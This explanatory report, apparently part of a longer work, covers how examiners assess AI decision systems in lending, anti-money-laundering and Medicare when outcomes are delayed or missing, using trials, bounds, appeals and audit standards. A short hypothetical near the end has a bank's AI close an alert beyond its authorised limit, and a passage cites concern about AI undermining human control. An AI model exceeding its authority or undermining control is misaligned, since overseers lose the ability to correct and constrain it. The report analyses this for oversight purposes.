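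A lender that gives trial loans to some rejected applicants can learn more for the same money by concentrating on those just below the cut-off, who are the most likely to have been rejected by mistake and the cheapest to test. It might give them a 1 in 5 chance of a trial loan and other rejected applicants a 1 in 20 chance, then weight the results to account for the different odds. It will learn nothing about applicants who have no chance of a trial loan. The staff who collect repayments shouldn't know which loans belong to the trial, or they may try harder to collect from those borrowers.

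### When random exceptions are acceptable

Such trials are easiest to defend when the person concerned gains from the exception, the organisation bears most of the cost and any harm is small. A modest loan nearly meets these conditions, although a borrower who defaults ends up with debts and a damaged credit record. Where the law requires lenders to check that applicants can afford a loan, a lender can't skip the check for an experiment.

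As a milder option, the invented bank can send its investigators 100 randomly chosen closures each month, as if the system had escalated them. This takes staff time and intrudes on customers who are mostly honest. The investigators' verdicts are only reference judgments, but without this review nobody would look at these cases again.

In the reverse experiment, the bank would randomly close alerts that the system would have escalated, ignoring activity it may have a legal duty to report. A court also should not randomly release defendants whom a judge considers dangerous, because strangers would bear the risk. Randomly refusing loans would be harmful, and also pointless because a refused applicant produces no outcome to learn from.

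### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

When a lottery isn't possible, existing differences between deciders may provide some of the same information. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications at random, so the two groups of applicants should be alike. The lenient officer approves 900, of whom 90 default, and the strict one approves 700, of whom 28 default. If the lenient officer also approves everyone the strict one would have approved, her 200 extra approvals led to 62 extra defaults, a rate of 31%.

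An examiner can use the same records to test an AI system. The system ranks the lenient officer's 900 borrowers by risk and removes the riskiest 200, leaving 700, the same number the strict officer approved. If only 20 of those 700 defaulted, the system chose better than the strict officer. The records don't show whether the 100 applicants the lenient officer refused would have repaid, so the comparison works best if the system would have refused most of them too.

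Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this reasoning to bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In their simulations, using an algorithm could reduce pretrial "crime" (their term, mainly for missed court dates) by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 42% without increasing crime.

This method is harder to use when a single AI system decides every case with one threshold, because there is no stricter decision-maker to compare it with. If the lender changed its threshold in May, the examiner could compare decisions before and after the change, but would have to assume that April's applicants were like June's. A rise in interest rates would be enough to make that assumption false.

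An examiner who doubts all these assumptions can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the known facts allow. Suppose she counts a refusal as wrong whenever the applicant would have repaid. The lender's system then made between 40 and 240 wrong decisions, an error rate of 4% to 24%. The 20 trial loans would narrow this range to roughly 13% to 22%. Many of the refusals counted as wrong may still have been sound given the evidence.

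### Randomising the advice

Where a person makes the final decision, an organisation can randomise who sees the AI's advice without randomising the decisions themselves. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues set out the mathematics of this design, which they developed with the statistician Kosuke Imai. They applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released.

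In an invented version, a judge handles 2,000 cases and sees the AI's recommendation in a random half of them:

| | 1,000 cases without advice | 1,000 cases with advice |
|---|---|---|
| No cash required, arrested again | 140 | 110 |
| No cash required, not arrested again | 560 | 540 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 350 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. But because the groups are random, the total number of people who would stay out of trouble without cash bail should be about the same in both, say *N*. The judge imposed cash bail unnecessarily on *N* − 560 people without advice and *N* − 540 with it, an increase of 20. The advice also prevented 30 releases that ended in a new arrest. *N* cancels out, so the examiner can say that the advice led to 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases without knowing either group's error rate.

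Whether that is an improvement depends on how the examiner weighs the two mistakes. If one unnecessary cash bail is twice as bad as one new arrest, the 20 extra unnecessary cash bails outweigh the 30 new arrests that the advice prevented.

The design assumes that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision, which would be false if judges told defendants their scores. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the next. If the judge learns patterns in the scores and applies them to cases without advice, the difference between the groups will shrink.

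The real experiment tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The judge went against the resulting recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it but did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

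The researchers also estimated how decisions based on the score alone would have compared with the judge's. The experiment didn't test this, so they calculated bounds, allowing for either outcome in cases where following the score would have meant release but the judge imposed cash bail. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. So would following Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same information, though this is weak evidence about current models.

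An algorithm did better than judges in the New York simulations, but a judge did better than a different algorithm in the Wisconsin experiment. The courts and measures of failure also differed, so the studies don't settle which is better in general. The Wisconsin comparison of decisions with and without advice is more reliable, because the researchers controlled who saw the advice.

A lender could run the same experiment with its loan officers. The invented bank's system closes alerts on its own, so there is no advice to randomise. An examiner would have to rely on bounds or investigate a random sample of closed alerts.

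### Watching a system during the blind period

All these methods require waiting for outcomes. In the café example, the conviction came three years after the system closed the alert. At 9,000 closures a month, the system would have closed 324,000 alerts in that time.

Some outcomes arrive early enough to give a warning. Suppose 40% of a lender's defaults have usually appeared within a year of the loan. If January's loans have produced 10 defaults after a year, the lender can expect about 25 in total. The estimate fails if the timing changes. If the lender starts to offer payment holidays, for example, defaults will appear later and January's loans will look safer than they are.

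Other warning signs, called proxies, don't require outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, sorts them into seven categories, including changes in the inputs, changes in the model's scores, falling confidence and disagreement between models. It can also be a warning sign when staff override the system more often or customers complain more.

A change in the inputs is called input drift. Banks often measure it with the population stability index, which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share in two periods:

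PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Many people treat an index above 0.2 as a significant change. Suppose cash businesses rise from 10% to 20% of the invented bank's alerts. The index is 0.1 × ln 2 plus −0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08, so the doubling would not reach the threshold. A rise to 30% would give about 0.27. Solozobov describes the threshold as a rule of thumb without known error rates, and an examiner should ask which changes a bank's own threshold would miss.

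If a model's stated probabilities are accurate, a bank can estimate the model's error rate from their average. For example, if the model gives each answer a 90% chance of being right, about 10% of its answers should be wrong. But when conditions change, the model can keep stating 90% while making far more errors, so the estimate is too low just when the bank needs it.

When two models start to disagree, it may be because the cases are unfamiliar. But as with the banks' systems, agreement offers little reassurance if both models learned from the same data.

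### The card-fraud test

Solozobov tested three of the seven categories (scores, inputs and confidence) on 590,540 card transactions covering 182 days. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then altered the following five 30-day periods in three ways and checked whether the monitors reacted:

| What changed | Periods in which the monitors reacted |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three of the inputs | 5 of 5 |
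| Noise in the inputs, and some fraud labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, he relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until only 0.2% of the final period's transactions were labelled as fraud. The monitors gave exactly the same readings as on the unaltered data.

The perfect scores in the first two tests are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a reaction when the monitors' readings differed from those for an unaltered copy of the same period, which a working bank doesn't have. The monitors also reacted when the model's performance had barely changed. In the first period with noisy inputs, the model's F1 score, which combines how much fraud it catches with how often its fraud alerts are right, was 0.179, compared with 0.178 on the unaltered data. An alarm about inputs is a reason to look at some cases, but it isn't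 evidence that the system has become worse.

These monitors were certain to fail the last test because they calculate their readings only from the inputs and the model's outputs, which the model calculates from the same inputs. If the inputs don't change, the readings don't either. The readings depend on P(X), how common each kind of input is, but not on P(Y|X), how likely an outcome is for a given input.

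Suppose one in 200 café customers with ordinary-looking files is laundering money in March. Over the summer, a gang recruits café owners and teaches them to keep their card sales and supplier payments in proportion, so by September the share is one in 20. If the bank's mix of files looks the same as before, no calculation on those files can detect the change, however many files the bank has. Solozobov rates disagreement between models as moderately useful against such changes, but two unchanged models given the same mix of files will disagree as often as before. A second model trained on recent outcomes could help, but the bank would need to have those outcomes first.

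Reviewers need evidence from outside the inputs, such as complaints, police requests or an investigation. Solozobov recommends periodic checks against ground truth. If the invented bank fully investigated 100 random café closures a month, it would expect to find about one launderer every two months at the March rate and about five a month at the September rate. An alarm that goes off at three or more launderers in a month would have an 88% chance of going off in September, and about a 1.4% chance of a false alarm in any month at the March rate. These figures assume that the investigators recognise laundering when they see it.

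### Appeals

People sometimes challenge decisions they think are wrong, which gives an examiner outcomes that the organisation did not choose to collect. Suppose an insurer's AI system refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal against 1,000 of the refusals, and the insurer overturns 800. Even if the insurer decided every appeal correctly, the 80% error rate applies only to the refusals that patients appealed against. The rate for all 10,000 could then be anywhere from 8%, if the other 9,000 refusals were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

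The appealed cases are not a fair sample. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the 80% too high an estimate for all refusals. But some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

In US health insurance, the gap is about as wide as in the example. Many insurers require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get approval before treating a patient. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's traditional Medicare insurance for older and disabled people. The report also gives older figures for traditional Medicare. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace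 Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that insurers refused to pay in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Traditional Medicare requests, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
| ACA marketplace claims, 2024 | under 1% | 34% | under 1% to over 99% |

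The last column is calculated from the other two and again assumes that every appeal was decided correctly. In all three programmes, the appeals barely narrow the range of possible error rates.

More recent figures have the same problem. For 2025, 67% of appealed denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the ACA's federal marketplace, according to MedCity News (2026). The figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which uses data that a new federal rule requires insurers to publish. The Medicare Advantage figure is well below the 80.7% for 2024, but the two come from different reporting systems, so the fall may not be real. Healthcare Dive points out that the rule requires insurers to publish percentages but not the number of requests, so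 readers can't tell how many appeals the 67% is based on.

A refusal can be overturned on appeal even if it was correct on the evidence available. *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at one large Illinois practice, about 60% of the denials overturned on appeal had resulted from administrative errors, such as missing records or confusion about what the insurer required. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan, both the system's refusal and the insurer's later approval may have been correct. If the insurer's form didn't ask for the scan, the insurer is at fault, not the model. Examiners should therefore record why each appeal succeeded.

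Comparing insurers by their appeals is also risky. KFF found that the share of Medicare Advantage appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, while the share of denials that patients appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. If an insurer makes appeals difficult, only its most determined patients may appeal.

Appeals also reveal only errors that go against the person who can appeal. They miss cases where an insurer paid for unnecessary treatment or a bank closed an alert on a money launderer's account.

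An examiner can learn most of what appeals miss by sampling the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose reviewers examine 300 of these 9,000 refusals and find 60 wrong, or 20%. That suggests about 1,800 wrong refusals, plus the 800 already overturned, for an overall error rate of 26%. The plausible range is about 22% to 30%, before any correction for the reviewers' own mistakes. The examiner can still use the appeals to decide which refusals to review next. If 300 of the 800 overturned refusals concerned the same kind of injection, the examiner would review the other refusals of that injection.

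### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026, the US government began a large test of AI-assisted refusals in Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) requires prior authorisation for more than a dozen kinds of procedure in six states. Private companies review the requests, often with AI. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, they earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

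That penalty depends on patients appealing. If patients whose requests were wrongly refused appealed at the 6.4% rate seen in traditional Medicare in 2022, a company that wrongly refused 100 requests would lose its payment on at most about six of them.

Patients also have to know that they were refused. In February, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, wrote to the company handling Arizona's requests after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to patients or providers. The company said its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical reviews. CMS told New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company had three days to issue a decision. It told Washington's contractor that the company's "denial patterns" raised questions. Within three months of the launch, CMS had challenged four of the six companies.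 Hanson notes that CMS's letters don't establish whether patients lost care they needed.

The public has these letters because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. In September it released about 1,000 pages of records, which *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes as evidence of widespread delays and denials. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that two of the companies refused 5,944 requests in three months and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. We can't calculate a refusal rate without the total number of requests, and a refusal rate still wouldn't show how often the decisions were wrong. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that federal and company officials estimated that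 62% of requests in Texas won approval at the first attempt.

Some patients may give up on treatment without ever being refused. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one spinal injection. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. If he gives up on his next injection, he won't appear among the refusals or the appeals.

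The best evidence so far comes from counting treatments instead of refusals, which avoids this problem. In October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published a study of WISeR's first six months that compared changes in the six states with changes elsewhere. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't need approval, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

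Neprash said that the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only be delayed. An April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks.

Medicare can find out what happened after a refusal more easily than the lender can, because it pays for the later care of patients who were refused. Researchers could check whether patients in the six states had more emergency visits, opioid prescriptions or surgery than similar patients elsewhere. That would measure the programme's average effect, but not whether any particular refusal was right. TechTarget reports that critics also doubt that the clinicians who review denials are a real safeguard, since busy people may defer to the AI. The Wisconsin design could test this if the companies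 hid the AI's recommendation from clinicians in a random half of the cases.

### Look-back reviews

In a look-back review, an organisation reopens old decisions after outcomes or other new information arrive. The trigger might be a conviction, a run of defaults, a successful appeal or the discovery of a software fault. Auditors review past accounting estimates in a similar way, but a look-back at an AI system can also lead to changes for the people the system misjudged.

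An insurer can offer to pay for treatment that its system wrongly refused, and a bank can reopen accounts and file late reports. But some harm can't be undone. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refused three years ago may have lost the house she wanted to buy, and the launderer's money is probably gone.

A review that reopens only the decisions that ended badly can't show why they did. In the earlier example, courts convict 40 of the owners behind 1,000 closed café alerts, instead of the expected five. The examiner should mix those 40 files with 40 similar ones whose owners nobody accused, and hide the outcomes from the reviewers. If the reviewers find careless work in 20 of the convicted owners' files but only 5 of the others, poor checking probably let launderers through. If they find it in 5 files from each group, the main problem was probably the bank's estimate of how risky such cafés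 are. Some of the 40 unaccused owners may also be launderers, so the real difference could be larger than the reviewers find.

By then, the bank may have replaced the model several times. The look-back still matters to the customers the old model misjudged, but the error rate it finds is weak evidence about the current system. The examiner can run the 40 old files through the current model without the outcomes. If the current model closes 35 of them, the bank still has the problem.

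If the new model escalates 38, the result is encouraging but may be misleading. Its training data could include news reports of the convictions, so the examiner should remove names and other identifying details and block searches for later information. The model may also escalate far more alerts overall, so she should check how many of the 40 unaccused owners it escalates too.

Selective outcomes are also a problem when a lender compares a new model with its old one. Suppose the new model would approve 780 of the original 1,000 applicants, of whom the old model approved 740 and refused 40. The lender knows how the 740 loans turned out but has almost no outcomes for the 40 applicants whom only the new model would approve. If the lender had approved 20 of the 200 refused applicants at random, about four of them would probably be among those 40. Four outcomes are too few to judge the new model,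 so a lender that expects to replace its models should keep approving a few refused applicants at random every month.

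## How supervision differs from financial audit

A bank's financial auditors test samples of its records each year and sign an opinion on its accounts. Some of their methods carry over to an outside review of the bank's AI system and its closed alerts, but auditors answer a narrower question than supervisors do and have much more detailed rules to check against.

### Two outsiders at the same bank

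When the invented bank lists $2 billion of loans in its accounts, it implies that the loans exist, that it owns them, that it has left none out and that it has valued them properly. Auditors call these implied claims assertions and test them against an accounting framework. They look for material misstatements, which are errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. They aim for reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence.

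A supervisor wants to know whether the bank makes sound and lawful decisions and what it should change. She can examine closed alerts even if the bank has never made a public claim about them.

| | Financial audit | Supervision of judgment-based decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the accounts free of material misstatement? | Does the bank decide soundly and lawfully, and what should it change? |
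| Criteria | A detailed accounting framework | Laws and broad standards such as "reasonable" |
| Unit tested | A balance, transaction or disclosure | A decision and the process behind it |
| Error | A figure or disclosure that departs from the framework | A decision that no sensible investigator could defend, or a faulty process |
| Errors in a sample | The auditor projects them in money and compares the total with a limit | The examiner estimates a rate and looks for causes and similar cases |
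| Conclusion | A standard opinion on the accounts as a whole | Findings, ratings and demands for correction |
| Appointment and payment | The company appoints and pays the auditor | The law names the agency, which may charge the banks it supervises |
| Readers | Investors, lenders and often the public | Mainly the bank and other authorities |
| Powers | The auditor can refuse a clean opinion or resign | The supervisor can demand records and order changes |

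Supervisors, like auditors, can be paid by the institutions they review. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gets most of its income from fees on those banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners the way a company can dismiss its auditor, although it can sometimes switch to a licence that puts it under another agency.

Supervision and audit differ more in who can read the findings. Investors can read the audit opinion on a listed bank, but examination reports are generally confidential. In August 2026 the OCC proposed rules that would let banks disclose some of this material without asking first, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). The café owner whose alert the system escalated still wouldn't see the examiner's view of the system.

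An auditor and a supervisor can reach different conclusions about the same bank. In 2023, KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts 14 days before the bank failed. Accounting rules allowed the bank to value bonds it planned to keep until maturity at roughly what it had paid for them. A note to the accounts disclosed that these bonds were worth about $15 billion less, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity. The Federal Reserve later reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, and criticised its own supervisors for not acting more forcefully.

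The failure alone does not prove that the audit was poor. Critics argued more persuasively that auditors must also consider whether a company can stay in business for the next year, and that KPMG raised no doubt about this in its opinion.

### From errors in a sample to a conclusion

Suppose an auditor sets materiality for the invented bank's accounts at $5 million. He samples $40 million of the $2 billion in loans and finds that the bank has overvalued the sample by $60,000, or 0.15%. Applied to all the loans, that rate gives an overstatement of $3 million. This is below the $5 million limit, but another sample could easily have produced a higher figure, so he would probably test more loans or ask the bank to revalue them.

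In the earlier example of a weighted sample, an examiner estimated that 230 of 9,000 closures were wrong. She has no figure like the $5 million to compare this with, because the errors have no common unit. One of the 230 customers may be laundering more money than all the others combined.

Errors can cancel out in a financial total, but not in a set of AI judgment calls. If a bank overvalues some loans by $3 million and undervalues similar ones by the same amount, the total is still right. If an AI system reviewing the bank's alerts wrongly closes one and wrongly escalates another, it has made two mistakes about two different customers.

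Correcting the errors also achieves less in supervision than in a financial audit. Once the bank has revalued its loans, the auditor can sign a clean opinion on the accounts, but after reopening 230 alerts the bank still has a system that will make similar mistakes next month. Audits are most like supervision in this respect when they also cover a company's controls, as they must at larger US listed companies. However, those audits cover only controls over financial reporting, which mostly excludes the handling of alerts.

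### Is "reasonably closed" a suitable criterion?

Accountants also give assurance on matters other than accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. The main international standard for this work, ISAE 3000, allows them to accept a job only if they can measure the subject against suitable criteria. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They are reliable if different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances.

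Suppose the bank asks an accounting firm to report on whether its system "reasonably closed" the alerts in March. The criterion is relevant because it is close to what the bank and its supervisor want to know. It is also neutral, unless the bank gets to decide what counts as reasonable. It is harder to call complete, because it doesn't list the facts an investigator should consider. Some readers may also mistakenly take "reasonably closed" to mean that the customer was honest.

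Reliability is the main obstacle. Physicians who rated the same Penda visits agreed only modestly beyond chance, even with a scoring guide and example cases. If investigators agree no better about alerts, two accounting firms could read the same files and reach different conclusions. An accountant following the standard should then decline to give an opinion on this criterion. Offering limited assurance wouldn't help, because it also requires suitable criteria, even though it is a weaker conclusion in which the accountant usually reports only having found no sign of a problem.

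The bank could replace the criterion with more specific ones, such as requiring the system to open every linked account and compare cash deposits with the customer's expected takings. Two firms would almost always agree on whether the system had done this. But as with any checklist, the system could meet every criterion and still misjudge the case.

One possible compromise is to accept a closure if at least two members of a panel of three qualified investigators, working separately and without knowing the outcome, consider it defensible. The accounting firm would first have two such panels judge the same files. This criterion might be reliable enough for an opinion on the overall rate if one panel rejected 4% of closures and the other 5%, mostly the same ones, but not if they rejected different files.

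The bank could also ask the accountants to carry out agreed steps and report what they found without giving an opinion. They might report that the system had opened the linked accounts in 188 of 200 files. The supervisor would then have to decide how to interpret the other 12.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar problem about the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks outside verification is valuable but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control.

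### When auditors have to judge the future

Auditors can't avoid judgment entirely, because accounts contain estimates. A bank, for example, has to set aside an allowance for loans it expects to go bad, and it won't know the true losses for years. Under ISA 540, the international standard on auditing estimates, auditors can test such a figure by looking at later events, examining how the bank made the estimate or producing their own. AS 2501, the standard for audits of US listed companies, has the same three methods. An examiner of closed alerts can use similar methods: checking outcomes that arrive late, reviewing the decision process or having a panel decide the case again.

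An auditor's estimate may be a range. Suppose he decides that any allowance from $34 million to $46 million would be reasonable. If the bank sets aside $35 million, he has no error to report, even if his best guess is $40 million. If the bank sets aside $30 million, the misstatement is $4 million, the difference between that amount and the nearest reasonable figure. Banks have similar discretion under the standard for suspicious activity reports.

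Under the standard, auditors must also watch for bias in estimates that are individually reasonable. If the bank's allowance is near the bottom of the range every year, its managers may be trying to overstate profits. An examiner could apply the same idea to alerts that reviewers mark as "reasonable either way". If the system closes all 100 out of 100 such alerts, no single closure is an error, but together they show that the system leans heavily towards closing.

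Auditors also compare last year's estimates with what has happened since, mainly to decide where to look this year. Under ISA 540, this review isn't meant to question earlier judgments that were appropriate given what was known at the time. But if losses exceed the allowance five years in a row, the auditor has reason to doubt the bank's method. An unbiased method would produce such a run about 3% of the time if the years were independent and losses were equally likely to fall above or below the estimate.

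This works better for loans than for alerts, because the bank eventually learns how nearly all the loans on its books turned out, and the allowance is a single total, so individual mistakes can offset one another.

Audit inspectors also have few right answers to check against. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sends inspectors to read audit files. They usually can't tell whether the auditor missed a misstatement in the accounts, so they ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. The PCAOB reported that auditors lacked enough evidence in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

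Those figures don't mean that 39% of the accounts were wrong. Nor do they mean that 39% of all audits were deficient, because inspectors choose many of the files for their risk. Inspectors may also know that a company has since collapsed, which could make them harsher on its auditor. Audit firms work under far more detailed standards than bank investigators do, but the main public check on audits is still a form of case review.

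### Auditing content moderation in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applies auditing to judgment calls. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Some of their duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. But platforms must also enforce their content rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way. Deciding whether a post is harassment or a harsh joke takes judgment, just as deciding whether a café's deposits are suspicious does. Software makes many of these moderation decisions.

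The European Commission's rules for the audits require reasonable assurance. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each of the platform's duties, and each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the platform meets all its other duties.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. The auditors had read policies, interviewed staff, followed procedures from start to finish, tested software controls and sampled records, such as users' notices about illegal content. Tests like these can show that a platform acknowledged a notice, made a decision and gave reasons, but they provide much weaker evidence that the decision was right. The auditors found that platforms had met many of their duties but had not met some others. They declined to reach a conclusion on some matters that the Commission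 was already investigating.

The law doesn't define "diligent" precisely. Under the Commission's rules, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. If the auditor adopts them, the audit may show only that the platform meets its own standard of diligence.

Critics object that platforms choose and pay their auditors. The legal scholar Daphne Keller has a deeper concern, that such laws encourage platforms to turn judgments about speech into standardised processes that auditors can count. A moderator who stops to consider whether a post is a joke may then seem to be deviating from the process. Defenders can point out that the law bars auditors who have recently sold the platform certain other services, that the reports are public and that platforms must respond to recommendations within a month. These are advantages over having no audit, but they don't answer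 Keller's objection.

The Commission can enforce the law whatever the auditors conclude. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and its handling of researchers' requests for data. The Commission could impose that fine without deciding whether X should have removed any particular post.

### The 2026 guidance on bank models

In April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced the main guidance on bank models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, also replaces a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

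SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, including the language models that write explanations, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. The agencies excluded both because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The invented bank could therefore move the same 9,000 monthly decisions outside the guidance by replacing a statistical model with a language model. The agencies would still expect the bank to use its own risk management to choose suitable controls for that system.

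Even if the guidance covered closed alerts, it would do little to show whether the bank was right to close them. One of its main checks is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. The Federal Reserve recommends this check for testing expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on that judgment, but the bank has hardly any outcomes for its closed alerts.

Other parts of the guidance are more useful when outcomes are missing. Banks can benchmark a model against other models, and they should subject it to "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts who have the independence and influence to get changes made. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but it may if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

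The American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The regulators say they plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence. The framework that accompanies the bulletin is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. OCC (2026) discloses that staff prepared it with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

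The framework groups 16 components under six pillars: purpose (what a system may do), risk (the consequences if it goes wrong), control (preventing improper actions), oversight (who monitors the system and answers for it), resilience (recovery from failures), and assurance (evidence that the controls keep working). Examiners should consider how AI adds to familiar risks, such as compliance and credit risk, rather than treat it as a separate category.

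The OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four illustrative tiers, shortened here:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
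| Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own, with high impact and little chance of reversal | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision, while a person monitors it | Decisions on anti-money-laundering alerts, AI-assisted loan underwriting |
| Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve, with reversible effects | Summaries for credit memos |
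| Low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General productivity tools for staff |

The OCC lists alert decisions in the high tier, so the invented bank's system seems to belong there, but an examiner could argue that it belongs in the critical tier. Systems in the high tier are assumed to have a person who actively monitors them and can intervene in practice. At 9,000 closures a month, or about 430 per working day, one full-time monitor would have just over a minute for each. A bank can reopen a closed alert in principle, but it seldom has a reason to.

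Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for choosing a tier, including autonomy, reversibility and explainability. But the OCC provides no mandatory scoring formula and doesn't assign fixed controls to each tier, according to an article in the National Law Review.

### What the framework offers on individual decisions

The clearest test of an individual decision is whether the system had permission to make it. If a system acts outside its approved purpose, examiners may treat this as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", as Crowell & Moring quote the framework. Suppose the bank has authorised its system to close alerts involving up to $20,000, and the system closes one involving $50,000 for excellent reasons. Two examiners would agree that it exceeded its authority, so this criterion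 would easily meet the accountants' test of reliability. It doesn't help examiners judge the many closures that were within the system's authority but may have been unwise.

The National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including the inputs, the sources and tools the system used, human overrides and changes to the system. These records would give an examiner much of the case file she needs. Keeping them is in some tension with the October 2025 advice on decisions not to file a suspicious activity report, though a bank that logs closures automatically could follow both.

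According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework also considers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that would satisfy its legal duties, such as telling applicants why it refused them credit. An examiner should still test that rationale, as she would any explanation a model generates.

For testing, the framework mentions deliberate attacks on the system and language models as judges. It notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or a supplier updates the model. Human review counts under the framework only if the reviewer has the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output. After a failure, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent check that it has put things right.

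The OCC tells examiners to apply judgment in light of the bank's size, complexity and risks. The framework sets no prescriptive requirements, so it gives no acceptable rate of bad closures. Examiners still have to decide the hardest questions, such as how many files to review, what counts as reasonable and what to do when two investigators disagree. The OCC calls the framework a living document, so later versions may include more guidance.

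### What an examiner may formally criticise

In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, issued a rule limiting what examiners can do with "matters requiring attention" (MRAs), the formal findings that a bank must correct. The rule took effect two days before the framework appeared.

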